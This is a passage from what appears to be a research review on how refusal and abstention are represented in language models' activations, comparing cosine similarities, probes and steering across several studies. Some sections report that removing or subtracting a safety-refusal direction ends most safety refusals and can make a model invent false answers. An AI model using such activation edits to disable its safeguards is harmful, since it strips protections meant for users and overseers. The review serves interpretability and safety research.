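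Probes provide a further check, with results that the cosine does not imply. A probe trained on both kinds of declining together beat a shuffled-label control by about 0.45 AUROC. A probe trained to tell abstention prompts from safety prompts beat its own control by only about 0.11, so the models' activations barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

### Two studies with nearly perpendicular directions

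Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, reached nearly the opposite result using differences in means on Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine between the safety and abstention directions averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. In the best layer for safety refusal, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma 2 9B.

Aaliyan also weakened the safety direction during a run. At the strongest setting, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while abstentions went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. This is better evidence that Llama can abstain without the safety direction than the cosines are. The cosines are harder to interpret because removing the abstention direction had little effect on abstention, even though a probe on the same activations classified held-out questions perfectly. The abstention direction may mark which questions the model can't answer but not control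 whether it abstains. If so, whatever controls abstention could be closer to the safety direction than the cosine of 0.049 suggests.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied three reasons to decline in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it replies. They built a direction for each reason from 64 pairs of prompts that share a template. In a pair about missing knowledge, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks who wrote an invented novel. In a pair about harm, one prompt asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock and the other asks for a tutorial on planning weekly meals. In a pair about ambiguity, one prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out and the other specifies the 2006 film.

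Each direction came from the layer where steering with it worked best: layer 17 for harm, 19 for knowledge and 20 for ambiguity. The cosine similarity was 0.190 between knowledge and harm, 0.163 between knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.092 between harm and ambiguity. Yet steering with the knowledge or harm direction also changed how often the model declined for each of the other two reasons. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on unknown names but hardly affected safety refusals. Steering with random directions had no clear effect.

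In one case, Itai and colleagues asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall such a character, and its answer was uncertain. After they subtracted the harm direction, the model replied that Emily Lacey, a nonexistent actress, played her.

A cosine of 0.19 between the harm and knowledge directions can be enough to produce effects like this. Itai and colleagues pushed the activations by 16 units, so a push along the harm direction also moved them about 3 units along the knowledge direction ($16 \times 0.19$). They found that even small pushes along each kind's own direction had noticeable effects. Later layers could also combine two signals that are perpendicular where the experimenter intervenes.

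The type of intervention may explain much of the apparent conflict with Aaliyan. Removing the safety direction deletes only the component that the activations already have along it, which is probably small for an ordinary question about an unfamiliar name. Subtracting 16 units can push the activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Llama's abstentions may therefore not depend on the safety direction at its normal strength, though subtracting enough of it may still make a model like Qwen answer when it shouldn't.

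### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Joad and colleagues compared eleven directions in each of three models. Six come from requests that breach safety or content rules, and one comes from over-refusals. The other four come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil: questions that treat the model as human, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and tasks that need abilities the model lacks. None of the eleven isolates missing knowledge, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about "I don't know" responses.

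In Gemma 2 9B, the six safety and content-policy directions have cosines of 0.13 to 0.72 with the four other directions, with an average of 0.47. Directions built from different samples of the same kind have cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

An average cosine of 0.47 is also weaker evidence of overlap than it looks, because all ten directions subtract the activations of harmless prompts from the same collection, WildGuardMix. If the average activations for two kinds of declined prompt and for the harmless prompts lie equally far from a common centre, in unrelated directions, the three averages form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the harmless corner to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 even though the two kinds of declining have nothing in common.

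The similarity also depends on where the prompts come from. Harmful requests from WildGuardMix give a direction whose cosines with the directions for the four non-safety kinds are only 0.13 to 0.31. Harmful requests from CoCoNot, which also supplied the four non-safety kinds, give cosines of 0.55 to 0.72. The two sets of harmful requests may differ in substance, but a gap this large suggests that the directions also reflect a good deal of dataset style.

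Although the directions differ, adding any of them at the highest strength had a similar effect on 200 test prompts, making Gemma refuse 92–100% of those that warranted refusal and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Almost any directions that cause refusal would have similar effects at that strength, because Gemma refuses nearly every prompt. At 60% of that strength, the safety, content-policy and over-refusal directions made Gemma refuse 96–100% of harmless prompts, compared with 47–71% for the other four.

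The trade-off between refusing the right prompts and refusing harmless ones looks much the same across directions. With the incomplete-request direction at strength 60, Gemma refused 94% of the prompts that warranted it and 47% of the harmless ones. With the WildGuardMix direction at strength 30, the figures were 97% and 59%. The directions differ more in how the refusal sounds. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model said under one direction that it was an AI and not capable of stealing, and under another that it didn't understand.

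Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects to a core of shared features in a sparse autoencoder. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 of the 16,384 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. But few features are active on any one token, so the top 1,000 may include features that never fired. Those would tie at zero and could appear in every list. The intervention results are better evidence for a shared mechanism.

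Removing a safety direction ended at least 89% of Gemma's refusals on prompts from WildGuardMix and SORRY-Bench, and 55–66% of those on the four non-safety kinds of prompt. Losing more than half of the non-safety refusals implies that the two groups share a substantial part of their internal signal, though Joad and colleagues emphasise the refusals that remained. The size of the shared part is uncertain, because in a second test with other prompts, a direction built from selected WildGuardMix examples ended 96% of the safety, content-policy and over-refusal cases but only 25% of the others.

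### Recognising an impossible question

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) tested 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on questions that a formal rule makes unanswerable, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, or a line of Python that raises an error. A single direction separated these questions from answerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.94. Its cosine with the safety-refusal direction averaged 0.087 and did not exceed 0.13 for any combination of model and subject.

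Before measuring cosines, Du and Hu removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most, to strip out topic and format. Without that step, the mean cosine was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78. By their calculation, topic and format accounted for about 81% of the larger figure. Comparisons that skip this step could therefore produce a high cosine for reasons unrelated to declining to answer.

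The recognition direction encodes that a question is impossible, but models often encode this without abstaining. Du and Hu found no explicit refusals among 50 impossible questions in any setting where they looked for them. They therefore built another direction from behaviour, contrasting replies that pointed out the problem with replies that answered anyway. Its cosine similarity was 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. Comparing this direction with safety refusal is closer to comparing two ways of declining, although objecting to an impossible calculation is still different from saying "I don't know".

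The separation seems to predate chat training. Across six pairs of base and chat models, the cosine between the recognition and safety-refusal directions was already low in the base models and rose by only 0.037 on average in the chat models. Yet the safety-refusal direction, used as a probe, separated impossible from answerable mathematics with a mean AUROC of 0.83. Du and Hu attribute this to surface features that both directions pick up. A safety probe may therefore still predict other things, even if the cosine is low after such features are removed.

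### Why the cosines disagree

Three of the studies include Gemma 2 9B, so differences between models can't explain most of the gap:

| Study | Safety refusals compared with | Cosine in Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Requests about invented targets, with the same templates and topics | 0.71 |
| Joad and colleagues, harmful prompts from CoCoNot | Four non-safety kinds from CoCoNot | 0.55–0.72 |
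| Joad and colleagues, harmful prompts from WildGuardMix | The same four kinds | 0.13–0.31 |
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 0.12 |

Son and colleagues report the highest cosine across all layers, which makes the overlap look larger, but this explains little of the disagreement between studies. Their figure for Llama 3 8B was 0.79, while Aaliyan's highest for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.183. Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers, which could have lowered their figures somewhat.

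The requirement that all six models decline also explains little. It removed 56 of the last 269 sets, so about four fifths of the average would be the same without it. Language models had screened earlier versions for prompts likely to be refused, which may add to the effect. But Aaliyan's Llama also abstained on 82% of the questions meant to make it abstain, so the low cosine there isn't due to the model usually answering them.

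Itai and colleagues matched each prompt to its control and got a cosine of 0.19, so this matching alone is not enough to produce a high cosine. Son and colleagues also matched the abstention prompts to the safety prompts. Subtracting a control cancels only what it shares with its target. In the phone-number example, both targets name a person and both controls name an institution, so both directions would include a shift from institutions to people. The instructions for writing controls favoured public institutions for both safety and abstention prompts. Son and colleagues argue against a template effect because the activations on the two targets were less alike than those on the two controls, but that comparison cannot rule out a change from control to target that both pairs share.

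The topics of the abstention prompts are probably the larger problem. Of the 213 sets, 182 come from categories such as private contact details, forged documents, fraud, malware and weapons. A model asked for someone's phone number may refuse on privacy grounds without detecting that the person is invented, and the filter accepted any refusal. Some of the "abstentions" may therefore be safety refusals, which would explain both the high cosine and the weak result of the probe for distinguishing the two. Son and colleagues got a cosine of 0.76 on another 125 sets, but they derived those from XSTest, which is also full of prompts that look harmful.

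Differences in means tend to pick up topic. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that the difference in means between abstentions and wrong answers reflected subject matter and how recent the events were more than a trained probe did. But topic is not the whole explanation. Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then rebuilt the direction. When they turned safety prompts into requests for abilities the model lacks, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites had small effects and two had none.

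Most likely, abstention on ordinary factual questions overlaps only slightly with safety refusal, and the overlap grows when a question with no known answer also looks sensitive. Repeating Son and colleagues' analysis with plain trivia questions about invented names instead of the sensitive requests would test this directly.

### One predictor for all declining

Suppose that abstentions and safety refusals each have a direction that separates them from answered prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, and that the activations scatter equally in every direction in bell-shaped clouds. A probe along any other direction keeps a fraction of the separation equal to its cosine with the right one. That fraction is $c$ for a probe trained on the wrong kind and $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ for a probe along the bisector, which gives:

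| Cosine between the two directions | AUROC for abstentions, probe trained only on safety refusals | AUROC for either kind, probe along the bisector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

A probe trained only on safety refusals would be a usable predictor of abstention if the cosine between the refusal and abstention directions were like those Son and colleagues report, but it would barely beat guessing if the cosine were like Aaliyan's. Even with perpendicular directions, a single probe trained on both kinds of response would work tolerably well, and a separate probe for each kind would recover most of the lost performance. The success of Son and colleagues' pooled probe therefore doesn't require a shared mechanism. The table gives only rough expectations because real activations scatter unevenly, as the AUROC of 0.83 in Du and Hu's experiment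 illustrates.

The shared effect of steering in Joad and colleagues' experiments suggests that safety refusals and abstentions could also be pooled by reading the last layers, where the model prepares its opening words. In Son and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama, the common direction in the final layer favours "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". Pooling them this way would work only if the two open alike, and Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions usually open with its knowledge cutoff rather than an apology.

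A pooled predictor should also be scored separately on safety refusals and abstentions. If 90% of the declined prompts in a test set are safety refusals, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on refusals and 0.53 on abstentions still has an overall AUROC of 0.91.

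## Whether abstention and hallucination share internal correlates

A model that lacks a fact can abstain or give a wrong answer, and both outcomes could have the same internal cause. Under the one-signal hypothesis, the activations carry a single estimate of confidence. The model abstains when this estimate falls below a threshold and answers otherwise, and its answers just above the threshold are often wrong. Under the two-signal hypothesis, one activation pattern precedes an abstention and a different one precedes an error, so either pattern can occur without the other.

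The one-signal hypothesis predicts that abstained questions score lowest along a confidence direction, wrongly answered ones higher, and correctly answered ones highest. Lowering the confidence score $c$ should turn answers into abstentions, starting with the least certain answers. Raising it should turn abstentions into answers, many of them wrong. Models that abstain at different rates could differ only in their abstention threshold $t$. Under the two-signal hypothesis, a model could have a clear abstention signal and hardly any correctness signal.

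### Where "I don't know" falls on a correctness direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction that predicts, from the question alone, whether the coming answer will be correct. They studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference in means between correctly and incorrectly answered TriviaQA questions at the last prompt position. They then tested this direction on held-out trivia and, without retraining, on other kinds of question:

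| Test questions | AUROC for a correct answer, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction fails on word problems that need several steps of arithmetic, even in the 70-billion-parameter model, which otherwise had the most consistent signal. It works on simple sums, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Directions trained and tested on the same dataset predicted correctness reasonably well, but those from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another. The internal signs of a coming error may therefore differ by subject.

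The prompt required an answer in a fixed format, but some models still replied "I don't know" to some questions. These questions lay at the far negative end of the correctness direction, beyond those the models got wrong. The one-signal hypothesis predicts this order, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction measures confidence. The extreme cases for Mistral 7B fit that interpretation. Its highest-scoring wrong answers included a birth year for the painter Kazimir Malevich that was one year off, and its highest-scoring right answers concerned Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

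The position of the "I don't know" replies is partly a product of the labels, though, because the training data counted them as incorrect. If they make up a share $f$ of the incorrect group, the direction is

$$w = (\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}) + f\,(\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{IDK}})$$

where $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ averages only the attempted answers and $\mu_{\text{IDK}}$ only the "I don't know" replies. The second term points away from those replies. It would give them lower scores than wrong answers even if abstention and correctness had perpendicular directions. The effect is small if such replies were rare in the training questions. A cleaner test would leave them out of training and then see where they fall.

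### Abstentions and wrong answers in three small models

Kazei built the ConfabQA benchmark to separate error from recency, which earlier tests tended to mix. If every question about the period before a model's training cutoff is easy, "wrong" and "recent" become nearly the same label, and a probe for errors may detect only recency. ConfabQA therefore includes 153 questions about obscure facts from before the cutoff, 143 about well-known facts from before it, and 488 about later events, covering science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of the recent ones.

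To find out what the activations add, Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that never see them. One uses the words of the question, and another uses simple features such as its length and any year it mentions. The other two add the subject area and then also the category (well-known, obscure or recent). The table shows how accurately the probes separated abstentions from wrong answers, with correct answers left out:

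| Model | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Best prompt-text baseline | Probe | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.6% | 67.6% | 83.9% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 2.2 points |

The Llama margin is no larger than the variation between test folds. Llama abstained on nearly every question it did not answer correctly, so no probe could have improved much on the baseline. In Qwen, the margin was 9.6 points on recent questions alone, so the probe was not just distinguishing recent questions from old ones.

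Qwen's activations added much less to the prediction of correctness than to the prediction of abstention. The correctness probe beat the best baseline by 2.4 points on all questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between folds. The two-signal hypothesis allows for a readable abstention signal alongside a barely readable correctness signal.

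However, Qwen's abstention probe mostly detects that the reply will start with "As". The same analysis gave "Regret", "Formal" and "Alas" for Gemma, and "I", "Given" and "As" for Llama. Qwen's abstention probe worked best in layer 28, the last, while its correctness probe worked best in layer 18. By the last layers, the model may already have compared its confidence with a threshold and begun preparing the opening of its reply. A single confidence signal in the middle layers that feeds a late decision could produce the same pattern, so the margins do not rule out the one-signal hypothesis.

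One result from Qwen appears to support that hypothesis, but recency could also explain it. Kazei fitted a direction that separates abstentions from correct answers, and the wrong answers, which were not used in the fitting, fell between the two groups. All the abstentions concern recent events, compared with 61% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones, so a direction that tracked only recency would also put the wrong answers in the middle.

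### Pushing the model both ways

When Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards abstention, only about a third of its wrong answers became completed abstentions. Pushing the opposite way, by 1.2 times the activation's length, turned 77% of 30 abstentions into wrong answers and left 17% as abstentions. It also left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore affects whether the model attempts an answer, but does not supply missing facts or erase known ones.

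In Gemma 2 2B, a push about six times as long as the activation turned 87% of wrong answers into completed abstentions. Pushes 0.3 and 0.9 times as long as the activation converted 30% and 40%, compared with 3–20% for random directions. The one-third figure for Qwen is therefore not a general limit, though Gemma's 87% came from a push far outside the normal range.

Steering Qwen along its correctness direction tests the one-signal hypothesis more directly, since under that hypothesis lowering confidence should produce abstentions. Steering produced few abstentions, between 0% and 17% of the tested answers, and the rate did not vary consistently with steering strength. The strongest steering in either direction corrected 17% of the wrong answers. Kazei found that most of these changes came from the same few questions, where the model was already close to giving the right answer.

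This is only moderate evidence against a single controlling signal in Qwen, because the correctness direction came from a probe. In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness experiments, a direction near the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. Steering Qwen along the difference in means between correct and wrong answers would be a fairer test.

### What remains when the abstentions are removed

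Llama 3.2 3B has a much stronger correctness signal than Qwen, possibly because of its abstentions. Kazei tested Llama and Qwen3-1.7B on samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata facts that range from famous to obscure. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect cases, Llama's correctness probe beat the best prompt-text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, while the margins for Qwen3-1.7B were 4.4 and 9.6. Size does not explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points.

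The "incorrect" cases included abstentions, and Llama abstained on 62.9% of the PopQA questions and 31.5% of the TriviaQA questions, while Qwen abstained on less than 2% of each. Llama's probe might therefore have been detecting coming abstentions. To check this, Kazei removed the abstentions and trained new probes to separate correct from wrong answers:

| Llama 3.2 3B, margin over best prompt-text baseline | PopQA | TriviaQA |
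|---|---|---|
| Correct against wrong or abstained | 24.9 points | 21.3 points |
| Correct against wrong, abstentions removed | 20.8 points | 17.7 points |
| Abstained against answered | 18.4 points | 25.4 points |

About 83% of the correctness margin remained on both datasets, so most of it did not come from detecting abstentions. The percentage is approximate because string matching marked the answers in the top row, while a judge model marked those in the other rows.

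Kazei concludes that Llama carries two independent signals, but the test does not establish this, because a single confidence signal could also predict correctness among answered questions. Suppose a model has low confidence on 100 questions, medium confidence on another 100 and high confidence on a third 100, and would get 10%, 40% and 80% of them right, respectively. It abstains when its confidence is low. Ranking all the questions by confidence then gives an AUROC of 0.87 for separating correct answers from everything else. Without the abstentions, the AUROC is still 0.71. More than half of the advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5, therefore remains even though the example contains only one signal.

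Telling the hypotheses apart would require training a probe only on correct and wrong answers, then using it to score the abstained questions. If the one-signal hypothesis is right, the abstained questions should score below the wrong answers. Kazei trained a new probe for each comparison, so the two results for Llama could come from the same direction. The PopQA sample is large enough for this test, with 102 correct answers, 195 wrong ones and 503 abstentions. The comparison should match questions for popularity, since abstained questions may score low only because they are more obscure.

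Kazei also applied each correctness probe to the other datasets without retraining. Llama's probes kept 81% of their average margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the margins for Gemma and Qwen disappeared. These tests kept abstentions in the data, and on ConfabQA abstentions make up at least 475 of the 544 questions that Llama did not answer correctly. An abstention signal that transfers across datasets could therefore account for much of the Llama probes' success on ConfabQA.

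### Weaknesses in the small-model evidence

Some replies counted as abstentions in ConfabQA are false statements. For example, Qwen3-1.7B wrote that there was no United States Attorney General as of February 2025, and the same model, acting as judge, labelled this reply an abstention. A stricter grader, based on Google's Gemini with web search, matched 87% of the judge's labels but marked 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers.

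The contrast between the abstention and correctness signals in Qwen depends partly on whether a confident denial that something exists counts as an abstention. Under the stricter labels, the abstention probe's margin over a classifier that uses the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Both signals remain, but the abstention signal is no longer the stronger one.

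Kazei names several other weaknesses:

- Nobody systematically checked the reference answers before the experiments. A later automated audit of 400 recent questions flagged 22 with a wrong answer or false premise and 43 that were ambiguous.
- The audit also found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, which could fall on both sides of a training split.
- By their own recorded dates, 107 of the "recent" questions concern facts from before the stated cutoff.
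- The prompt-text baselines are handmade, so a better text classifier might reduce the margins.
- The models have at most 4 billion parameters, and comparisons between families cannot separate the effect of training from other differences.

The probes also read only the last prompt position. A weak correctness signal there does not mean that the model lacks one later, when it writes the answer.

### Uncertain and confident errors

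Wrong answers may differ in kind. Sadeghi and Becker gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompt allowed "I don't know" and used it as the example reply to a question about a fictional person. The models abstained on 57–78% of the questions and answered 11–21% correctly.

For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and five sampled ones. When none of the six was correct, they called the error confident if the greedy answer recurred in at least four of the samples and uncertain if it recurred in at most two. Confidence here means consistency, so a model that names the same wrong film director nearly every time is making a confident error.

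They then pushed the activations towards "unknown". The direction was the difference in means between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. They fixed the strength so that the push changed the model's predictions on unrelated text only slightly. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose in each group:

| Group | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
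|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 (of 180 questions) | +30 (of 123) | +18 (of 328) |
| Confident errors | +5 (of 259) | +4 (of 83) | +2 (of 576) |
| Correct answers | +7 (of 845) | +3 (of 472) | +1 (of 644) |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

The one-signal hypothesis explains this pattern if uncertain errors lie just above the confidence threshold and confident errors lie far above it. A small drop in confidence would then turn uncertain errors into abstentions but not confident ones. The push affected confident errors about as little as correct answers. A push four times as strong raised Llama's abstention on confident errors by 40 points, but it also raised abstention on correct answers by 33.

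But the selective effect does not require an internal estimate of confidence. An uncertain model spreads probability over many answers, so the best one has only a small lead over "I don't know". Any push that favours abstention will reverse a small lead more often than a large one. Random directions also moved uncertain errors more than confident ones. The extra effect of the "unknown" direction shows that it favours abstention specifically, but not that the model uses it to measure what it knows.

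The labels make the "unknown" direction mainly an abstention direction. Abstentions make up 82% of the questions with no correct answer for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not build a direction from wrong answers alone, so they could not check whether such a direction would also produce abstentions.

A probe trained on the same labels partly distinguished uncertain errors from confident ones. With a threshold set on correct answers, it flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident errors. But its AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.59–0.71, compared with 0.69–0.87 for the entropy of the first answer token. The advantage of entropy was statistically clear in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen.

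Entropy has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it is calculated from the model's output probabilities, and whether an answer recurs across samples depends on those same probabilities. The probe's target was instead whether any of the six answers was correct. The result therefore does not show that the activations lack information about the kind of error, since the last layer's activations determine the entropy.

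Entropy did badly on another comparison. Sadeghi and Becker took the questions on which the greedy reply was wrong or an abstention, and tested how well entropy and the probe predicted whether any sampled answer was correct. First-token entropy was near or below chance in Llama and Gemma, and the probe beat it in all three models, by 0.09 to 0.37 AUROC. A model can assign nearly all its probability to a reply that begins "I don't know", which gives low entropy even though the model lacks the answer. So if a single confidence signal exists, it must concern the answer to the question and not just the next word. Kazei found the same problem in Qwen3-1.7B, whose most fluent abstentions and most fluent wrong answers both had average token probabilities of about 0.95.

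### Confidence measured before abstention is an option

If confidence controls abstention, a model's confidence when it has to answer should predict whether it abstains when given the option. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability that each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

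The earlier confidence strongly predicted abstention. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternatives tested, which included the question's difficulty, subject and phrasing, and how easily a search could find relevant information. This supports a link between confidence and abstention in models much larger than Kazei's. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so the experiment may partly measure how models respond to that warning.

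Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 27B. They built a direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, and steering towards low confidence increased it.

That experiment does not fully separate confidence from abstention, because the researchers ranked questions by the model's confidence in its answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The average probability of the abstaining option was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group, so the direction contains some of the tendency to abstain that it was meant to explain. A direction built from the first round, which had no option to abstain, would avoid this.

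In a separate step, each of these models saw its own answer and rated its confidence in words. These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet they helped predict abstention beyond what the probabilities could. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on a threshold applied to an internal confidence representation with several dimensions. This is close to the one-signal hypothesis, but it allows a model to abstain for reasons only weakly related to whether its answer would be wrong.

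### Which hypothesis fits which model

For Qwen3-1.7B, the two-signal hypothesis fits better. The model abstains only on questions about recent events and gives wrong answers to obscure questions about earlier ones. A single confidence threshold would explain this only if the model were more confident about obscure old facts than about recent ones. But the average token probability of its answers was slightly lower on the obscure questions, which suggests the reverse. Date seems to affect abstention separately from confidence, whichever grader's labels are right.

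The results for Gemma 2 2B are less clear. The model has the clearest abstention signal of Kazei's three models, but its correctness probe, trained on ConfabQA, was right on only 38% of PopQA questions, where always predicting "incorrect" would have been right on 80%. Its signal for coming errors therefore seems to depend on the type of question, which is evidence against one general confidence estimate. However, familiarity with a name influences the model's abstentions, and could also lead it to answer wrongly when the name is familiar but the fact is missing, so abstention and hallucination may still share part of their cause.

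Both abstention and correctness can be read from the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B, but the evidence does not show whether their signals are separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, a confidence threshold explains abstentions and uncertain errors well, although small margins between possible replies could produce the same steering results. Among the larger models, the evidence for a shared confidence signal is strongest in Gemma 3 27B, the only one of them that Kumaran and colleagues steered.

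A shared signal would still miss many hallucinations. Confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the push towards "unknown" barely affected the confident ones. In Llama, the push turned about 90 of the 439 uncertain and confident errors into abstentions but lost 63 correct answers. In Gemma, it turned about 70 of 904 errors into abstentions and lost 5 correct answers. The remaining errors respond to the abstention direction much as correct answers do, so a predictor of abstention will often classify them as safe to answer.

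## What activations add to the question's wording and the model's own forecast

A probe can forecast refusals well without detecting anything specific to the model. Suppose a test set has 100 questions about weapons and 100 about medicine, and the model refuses 80 of the weapons questions and 20 of the medical ones. A probe that detects only the topic has an AUROC of 0.80, although it does no better than guessing within either topic. A list of words about weapons would predict refusals equally well without using the activations.

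The model computes its activations from the prompt, so at the last prompt position they can't contain facts about the request that the text lacks. They can still be useful because, unlike a count of the question's words, they can reflect how the model has related the question to what it learned in training. How much they add depends on what the probe is compared with, which is usually a classifier that sees only the text. Harder tests use prompts with matched wording, new datasets, or questions on which two models behave differently. The probe can also be compared with the model's own forecast, obtained by asking the model what it will do.

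### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals from the text

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt alone, because outsiders had no access to its activations. They labelled its responses to 1,706 prompts by hand and trained a classifier that recognised refusals in finished responses with 96.5% accuracy. They used this classifier to label ChatGPT's responses to another 10,000 questions from Quora, then trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to predict those labels from the questions. On 985 hand-labelled Quora questions, BERT reached 75.9% accuracy, and logistic regression on words and short phrases reached 73.9%.

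Those test questions came from a sample of 400 sincere questions and 600 "insincere" ones, meant to shock or to push an opinion. ChatGPT answered 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. Always predicting an answer would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, and BERT's accuracy was about 7 points higher. Much of that gain probably came from topic. In the logistic regression, "trump", "muslims" and "stupid" were among the strongest predictors of refusal, while "what are" predicted an answer.

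The target was also broader than refusal. Of the 646 hand-labelled responses that Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals, only 346 declined outright. Most of the others answered a more acceptable question or contradicted the prompt's premise.

With open models, researchers can compare a probe with a text classifier on the same questions, and the results vary. Kazei's abstention probes clearly beat the best prompt-text baseline in two small models but not in a third. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies systems that must decide whether to act or hold back, reports that probes have only a modest advantage over a word-based classifier before the model starts to reason. For hallucinations, *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) concludes that the model's own contribution to prediction is substantially smaller than earlier studies had reported.

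### When the dataset gives away the label

A probe can also succeed by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, generalisation from patterns in science, and choosing the best explanation. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark also scored 100%, and the data cannot show whether the first probe detected the type of reasoning or the benchmark.

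Sahoo and colleagues then removed everything in the activations that the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole result, but the fall was nearly certain in advance. A regression on the benchmark's identity predicts the average activation $\mu_s$ for each benchmark $s$, and subtracting it leaves

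$$r_i = h_i - \mu_{s(i)}$$

so all three groups end up with the same average. A linear probe then has almost nothing to work with, even if the model does represent types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove real signal. The experiment therefore shows that perfect accuracy proves little when source and label coincide, but it can't show that the activations hold only format.

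Studies of refusal and abstention often have this weakness. Many take harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another, and SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different websites and datasets. Sahoo and colleagues recommend reporting how well a probe predicts both the source and the label. When source and label coincide completely, separating them requires new data, such as refused and answered prompts from the same collection.

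### Matched wording and new datasets

XSTest comes close to that design for harmful requests. It pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest's 450 prompts, always testing them on a type of prompt left out of training. He also trained text classifiers on the same prompts. He then tested whether the probes and classifiers could tell toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful in OR-Bench, a separate collection.

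| AUROC for harmful prompts | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Best text classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |

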